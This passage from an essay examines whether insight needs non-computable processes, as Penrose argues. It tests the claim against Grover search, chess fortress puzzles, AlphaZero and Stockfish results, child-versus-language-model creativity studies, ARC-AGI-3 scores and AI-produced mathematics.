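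Searching is closer to insight. Suppose someone stuck on a problem has a million candidate framings, only one of which works, and can recognise it only by trying it. A classical program that tries them one by one needs about 500,000 checks on average. A quantum computer could use Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, which starts with all the candidates in superposition, with equal weights. Each step reverses the sign of the right candidate's weight, then replaces every weight w with 2m − w, where m is the average of all the weights.

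With four candidates, one step is enough. The weights start at ½ each. After the change of sign they are −½, ½, ½ and ½, and their average is ¼. The second part of the step turns each wrong candidate's weight into 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0 and the right one's into 2 × ¼ + ½ = 1, so a measurement is certain to find it. With a million candidates, the weights start at 1/1,000 and the right one grows slowly. After k steps it is

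sin((2k + 1)θ), where sin θ = 1/1,000.

This comes closest to 1 after about 785 steps. Going on for another 785 would bring it back almost to zero.

This is a big saving, but a program can find the same answer without it. The quantum brain would also have to keep its superposition for all 785 steps, each of which includes trying out the framings. Even if microtubules could hold a superposition for 100 milliseconds, the most optimistic of Hagan and colleagues' estimates, each step would have to finish in about an eighth of a millisecond, less time than a neuron needs to fire.

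A classical program doesn't have to search blindly either. If a rule of thumb cuts a million candidates to 1,000 without discarding the right one, the program needs about 500 checks on average to find it. Grover's algorithm needs more steps than that to search the full million, though with the same rule it would need only about 25.

Grover's algorithm also doesn't supply the million framings. To produce them, the solver needs some way to treat its own assumptions as things it could change. McCarthy described how a program might do this, using an imagined robot that stores its beliefs as sentences in a logical language. Some of these sentences describe how it came to hold other beliefs, and it can also reason about its whole state of mind so far. The robot would store "the lines must stay inside the square" as a sentence it could examine and delete. This was a design, not a working program.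 It also leaves out what makes the nine-dot problem hard for people, who follow the rule without ever having put it into words.

If Penrose is right that collapse is non-computable, no simulation would work, however fast the computer. Nobody has a theory of such a collapse to test, so the evidence has to come from what people and programs can do. Penrose offered some evidence from chess.

### The pawn wall

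In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose used a chess position in which White has a king and eight pawns, while Black has the same plus two rooks and a bishop. The pawns stand head to head in eight pairs, so none can advance. They form a wall across the board with Black's extra pieces stuck behind it, and White can draw by moving the king back and forth. The chess computer Deep Thought, playing White, instead used a pawn to capture one of the rooks, which opened a gap in the wall, and it lost the game.

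Patrick Andrews, who reviewed the book for the mathematics magazine Plus (2001), explains that the machine worked only with long sequences of moves and countermoves and lacked the larger concept of a barrier. He takes Penrose to mean that no computer could ever discover what the barrier implies, but Andrews sees no reason in principle why a machine couldn't detect larger patterns or restate a problem in another form.

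Chess programmers weren't impressed by the position. In the online discussion *Computer Judgment*, Whittington (1995) knew of no program that could solve it but thought he could write a suitable rule in about two days. Walter Ravenek replied that his program Arthur already had one, which checked that the pawns formed an unbroken chain and that the stronger side couldn't capture any of them. He had switched it off because such positions hardly ever occur and the check slowed the program down. Another participant ran a commercial chess program on a home computer and reported that after an hour and twenty minutes it chose to move the king and scored the position as level.

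So a classical program could solve the puzzle in 1995, either with a rule or by a very long search. Neither looks much like insight, because Ravenek had the idea and his program only applied it, while the other program calculated until the rook capture looked bad.

Hartston (1996), in *Chess / Deep Blue seizure*, discussed what appears to be the same position and raised a better objection. He replaced one of the pawns in White's wall with a bishop. Taking the rook still loses, but programs with a rule about blocked pawns no longer recognised the position. A person who had seen the first version would have little trouble with the second. "Machines so far have no way to learn from example," he wrote. No hand-written rule about pawns would meet his challenge, which was to carry an idea from one case to another.

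### The Penrose Institute's puzzle

In March 2017 the newly founded Penrose Institute published another chess position, which Penrose had composed to defeat computers. According to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017), the institute claimed that the puzzle forces a computer into a search that soon requires more than all the computing power on Earth. The institute invited people to send in solutions and describe how the answer came to them, and it hoped to scan the brains of the fastest solvers for signs of insight.

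White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. But Black's queen and rooks are stuck in a corner behind the pawns, and only the bishops can move. All three bishops are on dark squares, so the white king can keep moving on light squares indefinitely. White just has to avoid capturing a rook or advancing the pawn nearest to promotion. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, White can claim a draw.

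The engine Fritz 13 scored the position as nearly 32 pawns in Black's favour, and Houdini 5 gave Black about 25. Both scores were badly wrong, though the engines' moves were fine. An engine playing White keeps moving its king because any other move loses quickly. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) quotes a later explanation by Penrose, who accepts that engines such as Fritz and Stockfish "played correctly and achieved a draw" but says they don't understand the position. Some programs on low skill settings did worse as Black. They avoided repeating moves, lost their bishops one after another and eventually blundered.

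The extra bishops cause much of the trouble. In *Penrose Puzzle*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, zenpawn posted the position, and a reader found that the engine Komodo recognised the draw immediately once he had removed two of these bishops. Markoff suggested training a neural network on drawn games that engines had scored as very one-sided. H. G. Muller proposed a simpler method, in which the program would list the pieces that cannot move, check whether anything blocking them could ever get out of the way, and leave permanently stuck pieces out of its count of material. This is close to how a person would explain the draw, and Muller thought it would take an instant. Two other programmers had already objected that looking for such positions would weaken an engine's play overall, but Muller thought the effect would be too small to measure.

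*On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)* (Friedel, 2017) proposes a fairer test, in which engines choose the wrong moves as well as miscalculating the score. White is far behind and has to give away a bishop to complete a wall of pawns. Engines kept the bishop and lost. Friedel also published a chess study by Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster who worked on IBM's Deep Blue, in which White has to give up a rook for a knight to reach a similar blockade. One reader replied that the engine Chiron 2 found the first move and scored the position as a draw straight away.

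Positions like these are called fortresses, and people misjudge them too. Another reader mentioned a 1981 composition by Paul Lamford that looks like a fortress, although the stronger side can break through. The reasoning that persuades people that Illescas's position is a draw would mislead them about Lamford's. In both cases they have a good rule of thumb and a feeling of certainty, which is less than seeing beyond doubt that something is true, as Penrose claims mathematicians can.

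### Programs that learn about fortresses

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learnt chess by playing against itself, without using human games. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 53 positions, including Penrose's 2017 puzzle, another of his positions, and many variations and blockades. The program had to judge whether White would win, draw or lose, so it could not succeed just by playing safe moves without knowing why.

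| How AlphaZero trained | Positions judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games against itself | 3.64% |
| Also practised from all the test positions | 96.23% |
| Practised from 36 positions, tested on 17 others of the same kinds | 88.24% |
| Practised from everything except the 2017 puzzle and its variations, tested on those | 11.76% |

AlphaZero learnt from the results of practice games it played from the positions, without being told the answers. When it also practised with the fifty-move count already partly used up, it reached 100%. The starting figure of 3.64% may be unreliable, because the paper also reports about 41% for AlphaZero with the same kind of training and the same amount of search.

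AlphaZero judged 15 of 17 new variations correctly, so Hartston's claim that machines cannot learn from example was no longer true. But when its practice had not included the 2017 puzzle in any form, it judged only 2 of 17 correctly. It had learnt only about particular kinds of fortress. Children who have learnt to bend a pipe cleaner into a hook similarly struggle to make one from pieces of dowel. Zahavy and colleagues write that the obstacles are the familiar problems of exploring enough and generalising to new cases, not anything "incomputable".

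Stockfish 15, which relies much more on search, judged 56.6% of the 53 positions correctly with twenty minutes for each. A web version of Stockfish recognised the draw in the 2017 puzzle when Black had one free bishop but not when Black had two. A second bishop on the same colour changes nothing, so anyone who understood why the position is a draw would recognise it in both cases.

Other classical programs build fortresses during games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a tournament game in which Leela Chess Zero was losing to Stockfish but saved the game by setting up a blockade. The paper attributes this to a neural network of the general type that language models use. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the game as seven pawns in its own favour. Its score stayed above three for more than 100 moves, and a score of three normally means a better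 than 99% chance of winning.

The Spectator describes a more striking example from April 2025. Leela gave up its queen to reach a fortress, in a position that Stockfish had scored as practically certain to win. People could easily see what Leela was doing. In these games, two classical programs differ in the way that people and programs differed in Penrose's 1994 chess example.

A program that recognizes fortresses well isn't necessarily the better player, since Stockfish won the 2025 match. According to its version 18 notes, Stockfish is stronger than any human even on old hardware. Programs can also compose positions that are hard for Stockfish. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) presents several that require a long search, probably because they have so many pieces. Their difficulty is less interesting than that of the pawn wall, which has a short explanation that a search can miss.

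### Children and language models

Chess has fixed rules, so it is an odd test of the ability to see a new use for a box. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested something closer to that ability in a study that Mensa's *Kids outsmart leading artificial intelligence models in a simple creativity test* reproduces. One of their problems is to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is associated with the compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. The researchers gave such problems to 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults, and language models from around 2023.

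| | Chose the object that would work | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 95.7% | 84.9% |
| Children | 85.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4 | 75.9% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude | 58.2% | 69.9% |
| FLAN-T5 | 45.7% | 74.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 8.9% | 59.9% |

The two columns come from different questions about the same objects. The models did reasonably well when asked which objects belong together, but most did much worse when they had to choose a tool and the object that obviously belonged was the wrong choice. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik conclude that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough for innovation. They see language models as a technology for passing on what people already know, like writing or libraries, and think that discovering something new requires acting on the world and learning from the results.

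The numbers support a weaker conclusion about classical programs. The gap between GPT-4 and the children is 9 percentage points, less than twice the combined standard error of about 5, so it could be partly chance. Text-davinci-003 scored 8.9%, but GPT-4 came out only a few months later, so whatever the earlier program lacked, a program of the same kind soon had. The task also requires less than insight usually does, because the right object is on a list of three and a child can pick the teapot without having thought of tracing something unprompted.

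The same researchers tried a virtual version of the blicket machine, which some blocks start by themselves and others only in combination. Four-year-olds experimented with the blocks and worked out the rule. The researchers gave language models, including ChatGPT and PaLM, a written record of what the children had done and seen, but the models didn't find the rule. Programs that learn by trial and error also struggled, even after far more training than the children had.

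The blicket task doesn't need quantum physics, because the Bayesian model that Lucas and colleagues fitted to children's answers is a classical program. The language models' failure reflects what those systems had learnt by 2023, and models three years newer may do quite differently. A retest would need new objects and rules, because some of the models that Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik tested referred to the published blicket studies when explaining their answers.

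### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games that come without instructions or a list of rules to choose from. The player has to try things, notice what changes, and work out both the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to a revised version of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

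In September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which gives Astra a score of 62.7% on the foundation's standard test setup. Astra scored 99.9% the same day on a different setup, with features OpenAI designed to help the model manage what it keeps in view during a long game. The 62.7% score is the fairer comparison with earlier models, but the 99.9% score is still a result for classical software because the extra features are ordinary code. The argument from insight is about all classical programs, not just language models working alone.

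These games test part of what insight requires. A player who assumes the wrong goal can't make progress until it drops that assumption, without being told which one it is. But the player knows that the rules are hidden, whereas people stuck on the nine-dot problem think they know the rules. A test with misleading instructions, or with objects whose usual function makes another use hard to see, would be more like the puzzles with the box and the candle.

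The speed of the rise also makes it hard to say what the systems learnt. The games used for scoring aren't public, which should stop developers from training on them, but a company can build many others in the same style. If practice on similar games explains most of the improvement, a very different test might bring scores down again, as happened to AlphaZero with the 2017 puzzle. Even so, the low score in March is no longer a good reason to think that programs can't do well at such games.

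### Mathematics that nobody had done

Penrose's main example of human understanding is mathematics, and programs have recently become very good at it. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems with definite answers. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), QbitAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared that the set was no longer useful for distinguishing between the best systems. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43.

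These problems are extremely hard, but the people who wrote them knew the answers. Open problems are a better test of whether a program can find something new. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, along with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others may contain errors.

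*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, an October 2026 article in The Next Web, mentions a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the primes, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one family of geometric objects. Mathematicians have had little time to examine either. For now, the manuscripts with Lean proofs deserve much more confidence than the rest. But Lean checks only that a proof is valid, so someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the result is new and worth having.

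If even a modest share of the manuscripts hold up, classical programs can find mathematical ideas that nobody had found before. That would make it much harder to argue that the everyday creativity of mathematicians shows a non-computable process at work. It would not refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. Every proof that Lean accepts follows from a fixed set of axioms and rules, and Penrose has never denied that a program can search for such proofs. He claims that people can see that the rules are trustworthy.

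### Whether the systems only recombine human ideas

The computer scientist Cristopher Moore finds results of this kind amazing but doubts that they amount to insight. In *Puzzles reveal the limits of AI*, he writes that AI "merely recombines its training data". This criticism has some merit for language models, which learn from a vast amount of human writing, including most published mathematics. It doesn't fit AlphaZero, which learnt chess from the rules alone and learnt to judge the fortresses by playing them out.

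Recombining known ideas also may not rule out insight. A child who turns over the box combines what she already knows about boxes, weight and height, and Euclid's proof uses multiplication, addition and division, which his readers already knew. If a new idea couldn't draw on earlier ones, people wouldn't have new ideas either. The objection would be more useful with a measure of how far a solution departs from anything in the training data, and a valid proof of an open problem would presumably score high on it.

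The related complaint, that a system has practised on similar tasks, is easier to test. Zahavy and colleagues left a whole family of fortresses out of training, and AlphaZero did badly on them. This is good evidence that one program generalised poorly, but much weaker evidence of a limit on programs in general, since people also get better at puzzles with practice and often fail to apply a method to a new case.

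### Answers and understanding

Moore also objects that a program can reach the right answer without understanding it. He gives the example of a magic square, in which the digits 1 to 9 fill a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. There are 362,880 ways to place the digits, and a computer can try them all in a moment. A person can instead notice that replacing each digit x with 10 − x produces another magic square, because each line then adds up to 30 − 15 = 15. If there is only one solution, apart from rotations and reflections, the middle digit has to stay the same, so x = 10 − x and the middle digit is 5.

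Both methods give the same square, so the answer doesn't show which one somebody used. To find out, we could count how many arrangements they tried, ask for a proof, or change the puzzle. For example, with the even numbers from 2 to 18, somebody who understood the argument would know without searching that the middle number is 10. Performance can therefore be evidence of understanding, and the web version of Stockfish fails such a test when it changes its evaluation because of a harmless bishop. But a program can also pass one. An algorithm can produce the whole argument about the middle digit, and a program that did so would have found the elegant method as well as the answer.

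Moore also claims that only humans experience the leap from confusion to clarity. Puzzles can't settle that, because the claim is about how solving feels. They also can't settle Penrose's claim that the engines don't understand, if by "understand" he means something a program could lack however well it judged, explained and adapted to every variation. He can use the word that way, but then the pawn wall is not evidence for his view.

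For another reason, performance tests can't settle his claim that people can do something non-computable. People might keep beating every program at some task only because nobody had written the right program yet. If programs matched people on every task tried, a defender of the claim could still say that the decisive task hadn't been tried.

The more specific claims about what classical programs cannot do have held up badly. A classical program can find the draw behind a pawn wall in chess, and some build such fortresses themselves. Engines held the draw in the 2017 puzzle on ordinary computers, so it didn't require more computing power than exists on Earth, and AlphaZero learnt to judge the position correctly when it could practise from it. Programs can also learn from examples and work out the rules of games that nobody explained to them. Kauffman and Roli's claim that programs cannot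 find new uses for objects has not been tested as directly, because the teapot study offered a choice of three and the games in ARC-AGI-3 take place on a screen. A much better test would put a robot in a room full of ordinary objects and give it a problem that its makers had never considered.
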